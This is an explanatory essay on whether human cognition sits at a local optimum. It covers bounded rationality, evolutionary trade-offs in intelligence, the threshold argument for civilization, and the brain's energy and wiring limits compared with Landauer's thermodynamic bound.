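# Whether the Human Mind Is at a Local Optimum, and What Limits Every Finite Mind

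## What it would mean for the human mind to be at an optimum

Human thought is limited in that a person can attend to only a few things at once, holds little in mind while working on a problem, and sees the world at an intermediate level of detail, as tables, faces and quarrels rather than as atoms. These limits may mark an early stage, with much greater kinds of mind still possible, or they may be good tradeoffs, so that a creature with a body could not do much better by thinking differently. The answer affects what to expect of a superhuman reasoner, and the evidence comes from evolutionary biology, neuroscience, economics, psychology and the theory of computation.

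*The Myth of Endless Intelligence*, a pseudonymous blog essay of May 2026, argues for the good-bargain view. It says that people perceive "objects rather than quantum fields, intentions rather than neural firings", and that this coarseness is useful because a mind that tried to process too much detail would risk paralysis. Abstraction means treating different things as the same by dropping detail that does not matter for the purpose. There may be a best level of it for beings of human size and speed, and the human mind may already be near that level. The essay claims that human intelligence is the most balanced kind for embodied agents, which sense and act through a body, in real time, in a physical world, but not that it is the greatest possible.

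None of this is evidence, since the essay contains no measurements or experiments. Its author also moves between different kinds of limit without distinguishing them. One passage discusses hands, eyes and hunger, while another discusses the speed of light, which would constrain even a mind without hands. The claim is still worth analysing because it could be true in one sense and false in another.

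### Goals, constraints and alternatives

Something is optimal only relative to a goal, a set of constraints and a range of alternatives, and changing any of them can make a true claim of optimality false.

A design is at a local optimum when no small change would improve it, given the goal and the constraints. For example, a walker packing for a week in the hills wants to be comfortable, must carry everything herself, and can choose any gear in the shop. If she plans to sleep in huts, and adding, dropping or swapping any single item would leave her no better off, her pack is at a local optimum. A pack with a tent, a mat and a stove might suit her better, but she cannot get there by improving her pack one item at a time, because a tent without a mat is mostly extra weight. The global optimum is the best of all the packs she could carry. If she had a car, weight would no longer limit her, and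 the best load would include a cast-iron pan and a thick mattress. Her old pack would be no worse than before, but it would no longer be optimal, because she chose it under a weight limit that no longer applies.

Let F be the set of designs that the constraints allow, and f(x) the score of design x on the goal. Then x is a global optimum if f(x) ≥ f(y) for every y in F, and a local optimum if this holds for every y in F that a small change can reach. Lifting a constraint adds designs to F and removes none, so the best attainable score may rise but cannot fall. Which changes count as small depends on the process that makes them. An engineer who can alter forty parts at once may easily improve a design that no single mutation improves.

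Most designs have to do well on more than one measure. The walker wants a pack that is both warm and light. If she discards every pack that another pack beats on one of these measures without losing on the other, the packs that remain form the Pareto frontier, the set of designs that nobody can improve on one measure without loss on another. The frontier usually has many points, some light and cold, others heavy and warm, and choosing one as best requires weighting the two measures. So the claim that the human mind is "the most balanced" depends on the weights, and the 2026 essay gives none.

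### Simon and the limits inside the chooser

The American economist and psychologist Herbert Simon made the thinker's limits part of the theory of choice. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he objected to the textbook "economic man", who knows his options, has settled preferences and can always calculate the best course. He wanted a theory of bounded rationality, meaning rational choice by an agent with limited time, information and computing power. He pointed out that some constraints on choice are part of the organism itself, since how much an animal can compute limits what it can do, just as how fast it can run does.

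Simon's example is the sale of a house. The owner regards $15,000 as acceptable, receives offers one after another, and takes the first that is high enough. In an appendix, Simon shows that an ideal seller would set each day's lowest acceptable price equal to the amount the seller could expect to get by not selling that day and acting optimally afterward. Applying this rule takes nearly complete knowledge of the probabilities of all future offers. A real seller instead starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in.

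This saves a lot of work in chess. From a middle-game position, there are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next sixteen moves (eight by each player). Simon tried two such positions and found that a player who looks for a clearly won position, instead of the best move, needs to examine fewer than 100 lines of play. The same approach works when options are judged on several measures. Someone comparing jobs on salary, climate and pleasantness can set a minimum for each and take the first job that meets all three, without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth.

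In a second paper, published in 1956, Simon used the word "satisficing" for this search for a good enough option and turned to the environment in which an organism searches. He modelled a simple creature looking for food. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version of his model, shows how much vision and fairly direct movement matter where food is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one spot in a thousand holds food. A creature that sees one new spot at each step has a 61% chance of finding nothing in 500 steps, while one that sees ten new spots at each step has a chance below 1%. If food were ten times as common, the first creature's chance of finding nothing would also be below 1%, and better eyesight would gain it almost nothing. Simon later compared the demands of the task and the capacities of the agent to the two blades of a pair of scissors, because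 both shape behaviour.

Simon's work does not support the view that human thought is at an optimum. He held that organisms generally do not optimize, and he allowed that their shortcuts may not be the best even among those they could manage. He also separated the question of how an organism should act given its limits from the question of how those limits could be raised, which the view conflates. Later theorists, with formal accounts of the resources that thinking uses, did bring back an optimum. As the psychologist Tom Griffiths (2019) explains in *Humans*, bounded rationality identifies the strategies that an agent's resources allow, and bounded optimality picks the best of them. But making the best use of limited resources does not show that the agent had the right amount of them. In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon made explicit that behaviour is rational relative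 to given goals, under given conditions and constraints.

### Three readings of the claim

"The human mind is at an optimum" leaves the goal, the constraints and the alternatives blank. People fill them in at least three ways.

| Reading | Goal | Constraints | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestral | Leaving descendants | A primate body, its food supply, its growth | Variants within reach of mutation |
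| Embodied | Acting well in the physical world | Having some body and acting in real time | Every design for an embodied agent, born or built |
| Ceiling | Reasoning well at any task | Physics and mathematics | Every finite mind |

Evolutionary trade-offs are direct evidence only for the ancestral reading. Even if that reading is true, the embodied reading does not follow, because it changes the goal and allows far more alternatives. A robot does not have to be born, and it can draw more power than a person gets from food. The constraints have changed for humans too. People multiply four-digit numbers better with pencil and paper, which hold some of what they would otherwise have to remember. More memory capacity would therefore help with that task, whatever disadvantages it might have had for our ancestors.

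The ceiling reading does not follow either. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that evolution fitted people closely to the skills of physical survival, and that chess is not one of them. Magnus Carlsen, by many accounts the best human player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, and it is no longer hard to write a program that plays much better. The ceiling for chess is therefore well above the best human. This example doesn't count against the embodied reading, because chess needs no body.

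Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had objected to this line of argument. They held that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine (an idealized computer with unlimited memory), meaning that it can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have finite time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Their argument is the stronger one on optimality, because assuming unlimited time and memory removes the constraints under which one mind could be better than another.

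If human reasoning were near the limit for all finite minds, it would also be near the best that embodied minds could do at the same tasks, because embodied minds are a subset of finite minds. But it still might not be optimal for leaving descendants. An animal that reasoned slightly less well but needed less food might have left more.

### How far a limit reaches

Whether a limit supports one of these readings depends on whether it applies only to human bodies, to all embodied agents, or to every finite mind.

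Human bodies are limited by the energy a person can get from a day's food, while a data centre has a different energy limit. Other limits come from having to act in the world and learn from it. The technology writer Kevin Kelly observes in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that experiments on living cells take calendar time, and that physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. These limits constrain a robot scientist as much as a human one. The most widely shared limit is the work that calculation takes. Gregory Wheeler, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, quotes a puzzle that the statistician Leonard Savage raised in 1967, in which someone has to bet on a remote digit of π. The standard theory of rational belief requires the bettor to know everything that follows from what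 they know, and so to work out the digit, even if the work costs more than the prize. Every finite mind faces this limit. As Griffiths points out, neither a person nor a computer can always take the action with the highest expected utility regardless of how hard it is to find.

A limit that applies to every finite mind does not by itself support the ceiling reading, because minds under the same limit can still differ in ability. The speed of light limits both a bicycle and a space probe, but the probe is much faster. The ceiling reading depends on headroom, the distance between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible. A universal limit shows that headroom is finite, but only a measurement or a proof about the task in question can show that it is small.

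### Whether "above human" means anything

All of this assumes that one mind can be better than another. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, denies that "smarter than humans" has any meaning, because intelligence is not a single dimension. He asks the reader to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus. Nobody has a measure for ranking them, and a squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could. He sees human intelligence as one of a vast number of possible bundles of abilities, and argues that no design can be best on every dimension.

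Kelly also asks what evidence there is that humans are not the limit of intelligence. He sets aside his objection about dimensions to ask this, as he must, because humans can't be at the maximum if intelligence has no scale. If that objection works, it counts against the ceiling reading as much as against superintelligence.

In reply, *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, accepts for the sake of argument that intelligence has many dimensions, and draws an analogy to baseball. Playing center field takes running, throwing, accurate hitting and powerful hitting, and every major league center fielder is far better than the post's author at each of them. Each of these players therefore Pareto-dominates the author, and there is no need to combine the skills into one score. A reader objected that the skills of a center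 fielder are well known, while the list for intelligence is unsettled. That is true, but the comparison doesn't need a complete list. A machine that was worse than squirrels at finding acorns but better than people at medicine, engineering and law would be superhuman at most of what people want intelligence for.

Some evidence also bears on whether abilities rise together in machines. Simon guessed in 1955 that on a broad intelligence test a computer would score as a genius on the factors where a human scored as a moron, and the reverse. Researchers have since looked for common factors in the test scores of AI language models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten tests, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4% for a set of frontier models. *The Rise and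 Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five tests, compared with the usual 40–60% in human testing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recounts that earlier analyses disagreed. One found separate factors for language modelling, comprehension and reasoning, while others found two factors or one.

A model that does better on one of these tests tends to do better on the rest, which makes it hard to maintain that minds can never be ranked. But the figures are weaker evidence against Kelly than they may appear. Many of the tests measure much the same thing, as *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* warns, and the factor describes how AI models differ from one another without putting people and machines on one scale.

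Kelly's remark about trade-offs is harder to dismiss. A design is on the frontier if, with fixed resources, it can improve on one measure only by getting worse on another. But a design short of the frontier can lose to a rival on every measure, and more resources or better techniques move the frontier. A present-day phone takes better pictures than a consumer digital camera of the late 1990s and calculates faster than a desktop computer of the same years, though it specializes in neither. Trade-offs would protect the human mind from a rival that is better on every measure only if the mind were already on the frontier and the rival had to work with the same resources.

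## What natural selection traded against intelligence

Evolutionary biology offers a reason to think that the human mind is already on the frontier. If a better memory or longer concentration had no drawbacks, people who had them should have left more descendants, and by now everyone would have them. In 2011 the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig used this reasoning to argue against the hope that drugs could make healthy people think better. Mice learn and remember better when researchers make the hippocampus, a brain region that helps form memories, produce more of a molecule called the NMDA receptor. A mutation could presumably do the same, yet Hills and Hertwig knew of no natural population that had the change. They reasoned that it must also put the animal at some disadvantage.

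They argued that increasing an ability eventually harms either performance on the task it serves or some other ability, and they had different evidence for each kind of harm. They did not claim that the mind is optimally designed or that nobody can improve it.

### Too much focus

Suppose someone has a few minutes to name as many animals as possible. She starts with pets, begins to run out, and has to decide when to switch to farm animals. If she switches too early, she misses pets she could easily have named, but if she waits too long, she wastes time trying to think of one more.

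Let F(t) be what she gains from t seconds on one group, with each second bringing less than the one before, and let T be the time it takes to switch. Her average gain per second is F(t)/(t + T). It is highest at the time t* where

F′(t*) = F(t*)/(t* + T),

which means that she should leave when the next second would bring less than her average. Hills and Hertwig illustrate this with F(t) = 1 − e^(−0.6t) and a switching time of 5 seconds. The best time to stay is then about 2.9 seconds, for an average of 0.104 per second. Leaving after 1 second gives 0.075, and staying for 10 gives 0.067. Plotted against time, performance makes an inverted U, so a drug that prolongs attention should help people who give up too soon and hurt people who already persist long enough.

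Some drug studies fit this. Randall, Shneerson and File (2005) found that modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, improved performance only in people with lower IQs. Farah and colleagues (2009) gave people amphetamines and tested how well they could find a word linking several others. Low scorers did better on the drug and high scorers did worse.

This is moderate evidence at best. Researchers have to give the same people several doses to trace an inverted U, but these studies compare different people and infer that the high scorers were already near the top of the curve. High scorers may also fail to improve because the test is too easy for them. And people who score badly once, partly through bad luck, tend to do better next time with or without a drug, which can produce the same pattern if a study sorts people by a score it also uses for the comparison.

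Even a perfect inverted U would show only that people persist for about the right length of time, not that they think fast enough. If the woman naming animals came up with names twice as quickly (1.2 instead of 0.6 in the formula), her best time on each group would fall to about 1.9 seconds and her best average would rise to 0.130. Any agent that has to divide its time, including a machine, faces a curve of this shape, but a faster agent's curve has a higher peak.

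### Side effects

One ability can also grow at the expense of another. Suppose two abilities share a fixed supply of some resource, and each scores the square root of its share. With an equal split, both score 0.71. A 70/30 split raises one score by 0.13 and lowers the other by 0.16, so the total falls. Hills and Hertwig argue that any trait at a stable evolutionary balance has this asymmetry, because otherwise selection would still be moving it. But the loss depends on the supply being fixed. With 20% more of the resource, split equally, both scores rise to 0.77.

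Hills and Hertwig's best-known case is Solomon Shereshevskii, whom the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria studied for years. His memory seemed to have no limit, but he was bad at recognizing faces because he noticed every change of expression, so a face never looked the same to him twice. They suggest that being unable to forget trivial details interferes with abstraction. They also cite savants, who have a spectacular skill but perform poorly elsewhere, and experiments in which magnetic stimulation suppressed part of the brain in healthy volunteers and brought out savant-like skills.

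Shereshevskii was one man, and savants are rare. These cases show that a great ability can come with a deficit, but not that it must, because people with an excellent memory and no obvious deficit are less likely to become case studies. The magnetic stimulation experiments are better evidence of a causal link, but a skill that appears when part of the brain is suppressed may have little to do with what natural selection traded away.

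Working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, is a more ordinary example of such a trade-off. People with more of it do better on many tests, including college entrance exams. They are also more likely to miss their own name in a conversation they have been told to ignore, and they recall fewer items from a list after a change of context. Missing the name is partly success at the assigned task, but it would still be a disadvantage where the ignored voice might be shouting a warning.

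In the most disputed example, Cochran, Hardy and Harpending proposed in 2006 that selection had raised average intelligence among Ashkenazi Jews over many centuries, and that the same genes caused a group of inherited diseases, including Tay-Sachs. Hills and Hertwig reported the proposal as established, but it is not. A population descended from a few founders can have a high rate of a rare disease by chance, with no compensating benefit. A difference in average scores also does not show what caused it. Anthropology.net's *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026) argues that the controls geneticists now use, such as comparisons within families and corrections for hidden population structure, count against genetic explanations of score gaps between racial groups. The case for trade-offs should not rely on this example.

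### Why we have not already evolved that way

In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg turned the same reasoning into a test for proposed improvements. Their "evolutionary optimality challenge" is to explain why, if a change would be so beneficial, people have not already evolved to have it. If there is no good explanation, the change probably has a hidden drawback. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) updates the test and works through three kinds of good explanation.

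The trade-off that limited brain size has changed. A baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis, and walking upright limits how wide the pelvis can be. Babies could be born with smaller brains and do more of their growing afterward, but a longer childhood used to be very dangerous. A bigger brain also needs more food. Brain size has a correlation of about 0.4 with cognitive ability, so these limits probably made our ancestors less intelligent than they could have been. Today, people in rich countries have caesarean sections, plenty of food and much safer childhoods. If someone found a way to prolong brain growth slightly in infancy, the benefits might outweigh the harms now, even though they would not have 50,000 years ago. Nobody has such a treatment, and the example shows only that the old trade-off is no reason to expect one to fail.

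Using stimulants to sleep less is harder to justify than enlarging the brain. The two would be equally good tradeoffs if sleep only saved energy, but sleep has other functions that scientists understand poorly, so Bostrom and colleagues advise caution.

Another answer is that selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, and people want other things. It would be very odd for a species to evolve a way to switch off its own fertility, but many people are glad to have contraception. People's goals can also differ from selection's when it comes to mental abilities. In the square-root example, an equal split is best only if both abilities count equally. Someone who cares twice as much about the first does best with an 80/20 split. A mathematician might gladly give up some sense of smell for a better grasp of algebra, though that would have been a bad trade for our ancestors.

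The remaining answer is that evolution could not produce the improvement. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the appendix, which is easily infected and could kill people before there was surgery. A smaller appendix seems to be more prone to infection, so each step toward losing it may have raised the risk. If so, the appendix is stuck at a local optimum, which a surgeon can escape by removing the whole organ at once. Evolution could not produce some other designs because of their materials. No animal could have evolved a silicon chip, for example. This answer is easy to overuse, because the challenge still stands if living tissue could have produced the same benefit in another way. Evolution's inability to make silicon chips therefore explains why brains don't run at gigahertz speeds better than it explains why our memories aren't slightly better.

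Beneficial mutations can also take too long to spread. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes about 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. That is about 230,000 years at 25 years per generation, which is most of the time our species has existed.

In *Algernon's Law* (1996), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an earlier, informal version of the challenge, writing that "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." He named the law after the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*. The law allows for small gains and for large ones that need many coordinated changes. Yudkowsky also thought that people could get around it by combining changes that would each do harm alone, or by accepting a disadvantage in fitness that does not bother them.

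Machines are not limited by birth, diet or childhood, so these constraints support only the claim that the human mind was at a local optimum under ancestral conditions. Training a machine may be expensive, but its designers can copy the result, while every human child has to learn from scratch.

### If intelligence was so costly, why do people differ so much?

People vary widely in cognitive ability, and twin studies attribute a large part of the variation within the populations studied to inherited differences. This inherited variation is hard to reconcile with the view that selection has settled on the best level of ability. Higher scores tend to go with higher income and better health, and people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. If gains in one ability usually came at the expense of another, people who did well on one kind of test should tend to do worse on others.

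These positive correlations do not rule out a trade-off. Households that spend more on housing also tend to spend more on cars, because rich households have more to spend, even though no household can spend the same dollar on both. In the same way, some people may have more of whatever supports thinking in general, through better nutrition or fewer harmful mutations, and this could hide a trade-off in how each brain uses what it has. The correlations do show that any trade-offs are too weak to be the main source of differences between people.

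Harmful mutations may explain part of the variation in intelligence. Every child is born with dozens of new mutations, and a few of them may slightly disturb the growth of the brain. Selection removes such mutations slowly, while new ones keep appearing. On this account, the most able people carry fewer harmful mutations, and the average person falls short of what the shared human design allows. The fitness peak may also be broad and flat, so that having somewhat more or less intelligence than the optimum made little difference to how many children our ancestors had. Either way, the average human mind can't be the best that human biology permits, because many people do better and seem to suffer no large disadvantage.

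This is consistent with Algernon's law because the inherited part of the variation comes mostly from a very large number of genetic variants with tiny effects. No known variant is a simple change with a major effect. But a person who inherited a great many of the favourable variants would have a major advantage without any single change that selection had rejected. Bostrom and Sandberg add that in many modern societies people with higher IQs have fewer children. If so, higher ability now goes with lower fitness, and the number of descendants is a poor guide to which minds think best.

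Ancient DNA gives some direct evidence that selection had not stopped. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed the genomes of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. They found 479 separate places in the genome where a variant's frequency kept moving in one direction by more than migration and mixing could explain. They also report that combinations of variants that predict cognitive performance today became more common over the past 10,000 years.

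Taken at face value, this would mean that the population was still climbing toward a local optimum, or that farming and denser settlement had moved the optimum. But the cognitive result is much weaker than the rest. Akbari and colleagues caution that researchers measured these variants' effects in industrial societies, and that nobody knows what they did for a Bronze Age farmer. Among the individually selected variants, they found a clear excess of ones that affect blood and immunity but no detectable excess for behavioural or psychiatric traits. According to Infobae's *La evolución humana se aceleró en los últimos 10.000 años* (2026), the geneticist Iain Mathieson found the evidence for single variants solid but had reservations about the conclusions on complex traits. The study therefore shows that human evolution continued after farming began, but leaves open whether intelligence evolved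 too.

### First past the threshold

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom takes the opposing view that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that we have this role because we got there first.

The argument depends on culture changing much faster than genes. Our line split from that of chimpanzees about seven million years ago, and its intelligence rose gradually over most of that time. Once some population could farm, build cities and keep records, its knowledge could grow enormously within a few thousand years, which is too short for large genetic changes. Humans should therefore be only a little above the minimum intelligence needed for civilization. If they had evolved far beyond that minimum before building anything, it would be hard to explain why they waited.

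Bostrom's account also explains why human intelligence is close to the minimum that civilization requires. On the optimality view, this is luck, because the best level for foraging has no obvious connection with that minimum and might have been well below or well above it. A species whose intelligence was still increasing would have to pass the minimum at some point, and would start asking about its own intelligence soon afterward.

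The timing of farming counts against this account. People lived in the Fertile Crescent for more than 40,000 years before growing wheat there. Then, in the millennia after the last ice age, farming began independently in at least ten places, including Mexico, whose people had no contact with the Near East. So many separate populations are unlikely to have become clever enough at about the same time. A better explanation is that the climate became warmer and steadier, which made crops reliable. The Conversation's *How the extinction of ice age mammals may have forced us to invent civilisation* suggests that the loss of large game pushed people into farming, and argues that humans had been intelligent enough to farm long before they did.

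Defenders of the threshold can answer that the climate was warm before the last ice age began, only about 115,000 years ago, yet nobody farmed. Perhaps those people fell slightly short of the threshold, and another hundred thousand years of evolution made the difference. But they may equally have been too few or lacked the accumulated know-how. Scientific American points out that humans spread across almost the whole planet with surprisingly little genetic adaptation, and many scientists credit culture for this. If the threshold was partly cultural, crossing it is weaker evidence of how intelligent the people who crossed it were.

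Miles argues in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024) that once a species has culture, its members no longer survive or fail according to their natural abilities, so selection stops making them smarter. Intelligent life anywhere in the universe should then level off at about our IQ of 100. Ancient DNA is evidence against the claim that culture leaves selection with nothing to work on, since selection on immune traits became stronger in the Bronze Age, well after farming began. Even if selection did stop improving minds at this point, that would not show that better minds are impossible, so Miles's ceiling would apply only to minds that evolve, not to minds that someone builds.

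The threshold argument also has a gap. A species can be just clever enough for civilization and still be at a local optimum for foragers, because the first claim is about the minimum intelligence civilization requires and the second is about whether small changes would have helped a forager. Being the first species to build a civilization gives no reason to think that humans are near the maximum possible intelligence, but it doesn't show how far below it they are.

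The drug studies and side effects make it plausible that few small genetic changes would have given our ancestors more descendants. This is evidence that the existing human design is near an optimum for ancestral fitness, but the uncertainty about where that optimum lies spans most of the differences between living people.

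## The brain's limits of energy, space and speed

Birth and diet constrain brains but not machines, whereas both need energy to send signals, room for wires and time for messages to arrive. If the brain is close to what physics allows, a built mind could not do much better with the same resources, but it might if the brain is close only to what neurons allow.

### Where twenty watts go

An adult brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of what the body uses at rest. Some estimates of the brain's power are half as large. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) gives 9.6 watts for the brain and 4.4 for the cortex, its folded outer layer. The estimates are compatible because the higher one measures the energy in the glucose the brain burns, while the lower one measures the energy its cells capture in ATP, the molecule that carries energy to where the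 cell needs it. Burning a molecule of glucose releases about 30 electronvolts (an electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules). A cell captures about 13 of them in ATP and loses the rest as heat, so 20 watts from glucose supply about 9 watts of usable energy.

Thinking hard barely changes the brain's total energy use. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) describes a review of brain-scanning studies in which a brain working on a task used only about 5% more energy than a resting one. The increase is about one watt, so most of the brain's energy goes to keeping it alive and ready.

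Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, which travel along fibres called axons and pass to other neurons at junctions called synapses. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) estimates that each spike uses about 10⁻¹⁰ joules and that the brain's normal energy consumption allows an average of at most 3.1 spikes per second per neuron. Single neurons can fire hundreds of times a second, so most of them have to be quiet at any moment to keep the average this low. This may be one reason attention is narrow.

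Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, estimated the energy the cortex uses for computation and for communication. Computation is the work a neuron does in combining its inputs, and communication includes sending spikes and releasing chemical signals at synapses. They found that communication uses 35 times as much energy. The abstract of their revised preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 3.5 watts of ATP for communication and 0.1 for computation. Their first preprint had 0.2 watts for computation and a ratio of just over 20, so an estimate of this kind can easily be off by a factor of two, but communication uses far more energy in both versions.

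Communication dominates energy use in computer chips as well as in brains. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, while fetching them from memory takes about 64,000 times as much, according to figures in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*.

Levy and Calvert also calculated that a neuron would get the most information per joule if it needed about 2,000 synaptic inputs to fire, close to the roughly 2,500 they estimated by another method. On this one measure, neurons seem to be near a local optimum. Yet they also found that a neuron's computation uses about 100 million times more energy per bit than the physical minimum.

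### The cheapest possible bit

That minimum comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who argued in 1961 that erasing information has an unavoidable energy cost. Suppose a memory cell is a box holding a single gas molecule. If the molecule is in the left half, the cell stores a 0, and if it is in the right half, a 1. Erasing the bit means making sure the molecule ends up on the left, wherever it started. One way is to take out the partition and slowly push a piston in from the right until only the left half remains. A one-molecule gas in volume v has pressure kT/v, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, so shrinking the volume from V to V/2 takes work

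W = ∫ (kT/v) dv, from V/2 to V, = kT ln 2.

The molecule is no hotter than before, so all this energy leaves the box as heat. A cleverer mechanism cannot do better. The erasure halves the number of states the cell might be in, which lowers its entropy by k ln 2, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least that much. At body temperature the cost is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

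In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), the physicist David Wolpert points out that this formula assumes two equally likely states and surroundings at a single temperature. If the cell holds a 1 nine times out of ten, for example, there is less information to erase, and the minimum average energy needed to erase it falls by about half.

Landauer's limit applies to erasing bits, and a computation does not have to erase any. A reversible computer, which keeps enough of its intermediate results to run backwards, could in principle use less energy than kT ln 2 per step. The limit also does not determine how fast a computer can run, or how many bits it has to erase to reach a good decision.

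Under this limit, a brain running on twenty watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Open Philanthropy has used this reasoning to set an upper bound on the computing power a machine would need to match the brain. The bound is very high. Divided among the brain's roughly 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, it allows more than 30 million bits per second at each synapse, while a typical synapse passes on a signal about once every two seconds.

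The table compares the limit with the energy used by some real events in brains and chips. These events do different amounts of work, so the last column is not a ranking of their efficiency.

| Event | Joules | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at body temperature | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 |
| One transmission at a synapse | 10⁻¹⁴ | 3 million |
| Adding two 32-bit numbers on a chip | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 7 million |
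| One spike | 10⁻¹⁰ | 30 billion |
| Fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 400 billion |

A rough calculation shows where a factor like 100 million comes from. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so 0.1 watts gives each neuron about 6 × 10⁻¹² watts for computation. *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020) estimates that a neuron produces a little over 7 bits a second. Each bit therefore takes about 9 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or about 300 million times the limit.

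Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, reach almost the opposite conclusion. They estimate that the brain uses only 1.26 times the minimum energy set by the Landauer limit. They simulated small groups of neurons, converted the activity into the arithmetic operations a computer performs, and estimated that a whole brain does up to 6.24 × 10¹⁸ of these a second. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) explains the last step of the calculation, using the same numbers. It assumes that each operation erases 128 bits, which gives a minimum of 2.37 watts, compared with the about 3 watts the brain uses for computing and communicating.

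The two results differ so much because they measure different things. Ma and Guo's figures imply that each neuron erases about 9 billion bits a second, while Levy and Calvert estimate that it outputs about 7. Levy and Calvert's count may be too low as a measure of erasure, since a neuron merges many inputs into one output. If 2,000 one-bit inputs are erased for each bit of output, their estimate of the brain's energy use falls from 300 million times the Landauer limit to about 150,000 times. But Ma and Guo's count is weaker evidence, because it treats neurons as if they did high-precision arithmetic, which neurons don't do. Ma and Guo themselves call the resulting limit a rough reference. The brain's energy use is therefore probably far above the Landauer limit.

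### Why doubling a brain does not double what it can do

Energy use rises in proportion to the number of neurons, according to *Information Thermodynamics*. The wiring grows faster than that. Grey matter contains most of the synapses, and white matter is the long-distance cabling between regions. Werbos and Wack (2026), in *Beyond scaling*, cite measurements from 59 mammal species showing that white matter volume rises as grey matter volume to the power 1.23. White matter has less than 7% of the volume of grey matter in the smallest insect-eaters, but nearly 80% in elephants and whales.

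Simple geometry predicts something close to this. Suppose a brain doubles in width, its neurons stay equally dense, and each keeps the same number of long fibres. It then has eight times as many neurons, and each fibre is twice as long, so the wiring takes up sixteen times the volume. Sixteen is eight to the power of 4/3, which is slightly more than the measured power of 1.23.

The penalty is modest. If a brain's white matter has 80% of the volume of its grey matter, and its grey matter becomes ten times as large, then by the measured rule its white matter must become 17 times as large, and the whole brain becomes 13 times as large.

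Delay is harder to avoid. Signals between the two halves of the human brain take a few milliseconds along thick fibres and more than 15 along thin ones. Signal speed in fibres with an insulating sheath rises roughly in proportion to thickness. For a signal to cross a brain twice as wide in the same time, its fibre must be twice as long and twice as thick, and so takes up eight times the volume. A large brain must therefore have longer delays, fewer long connections per neuron, or much more wiring. *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size* concludes from a mathematical model that brains probably give up some computing power to save space and energy.

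How much wiring extra neurons need depends on the brain's design. Doubling the number of neurons goes with about four times as much white matter in rodents but only about twice as much in primates, partly because the folding of the primate cortex shortens the connections. Living tissue can also support a larger brain than ours. The pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice as many as a person. Since pilot whales do not seem to reason better than people, reasoning ability must depend on more than the number of neurons.

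### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that the brain performs nearly as well as any practical computer could with the same resources. In a later summary, quoted in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, he places the brain near the Pareto frontier "for practical 10W computers", with good trade-offs between size, speed, heat and energy.

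He starts by pointing out that a bit is very unreliable if it uses only kT ln 2 of energy, the Landauer limit. At about 0.02 eV, close to that limit, random heat flips a switch almost half the time. At 0.1 eV the switch fails about once in a hundred times, and a dependable switch needs something like 1 eV, about fifty times the limit.

Cannell then applies this energy figure to wires. He treats a wire as a row of switches about a nanometre long, each of which uses that energy to pass the bit to the next. Sending a bit reliably then takes about 10⁻¹³ joules per millimetre, which agrees well with measurements of wires on real chips. The brain has roughly a billion metres of fibre. If the fibres carry ten bits a second on average, the wiring needs about one watt.

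He also estimates how much energy the synapses need. In his view, each one does something like a multiplication with 8-bit precision, using electric charge instead of digital logic. Getting that precision despite the noise takes about 100,000 charged particles per operation, or between 0.1 and 1 watt for the whole brain. Wires and synapses together therefore need at least about a tenth of the 10 watts that Cannell allows, so the brain uses at most about ten times the energy it needs.

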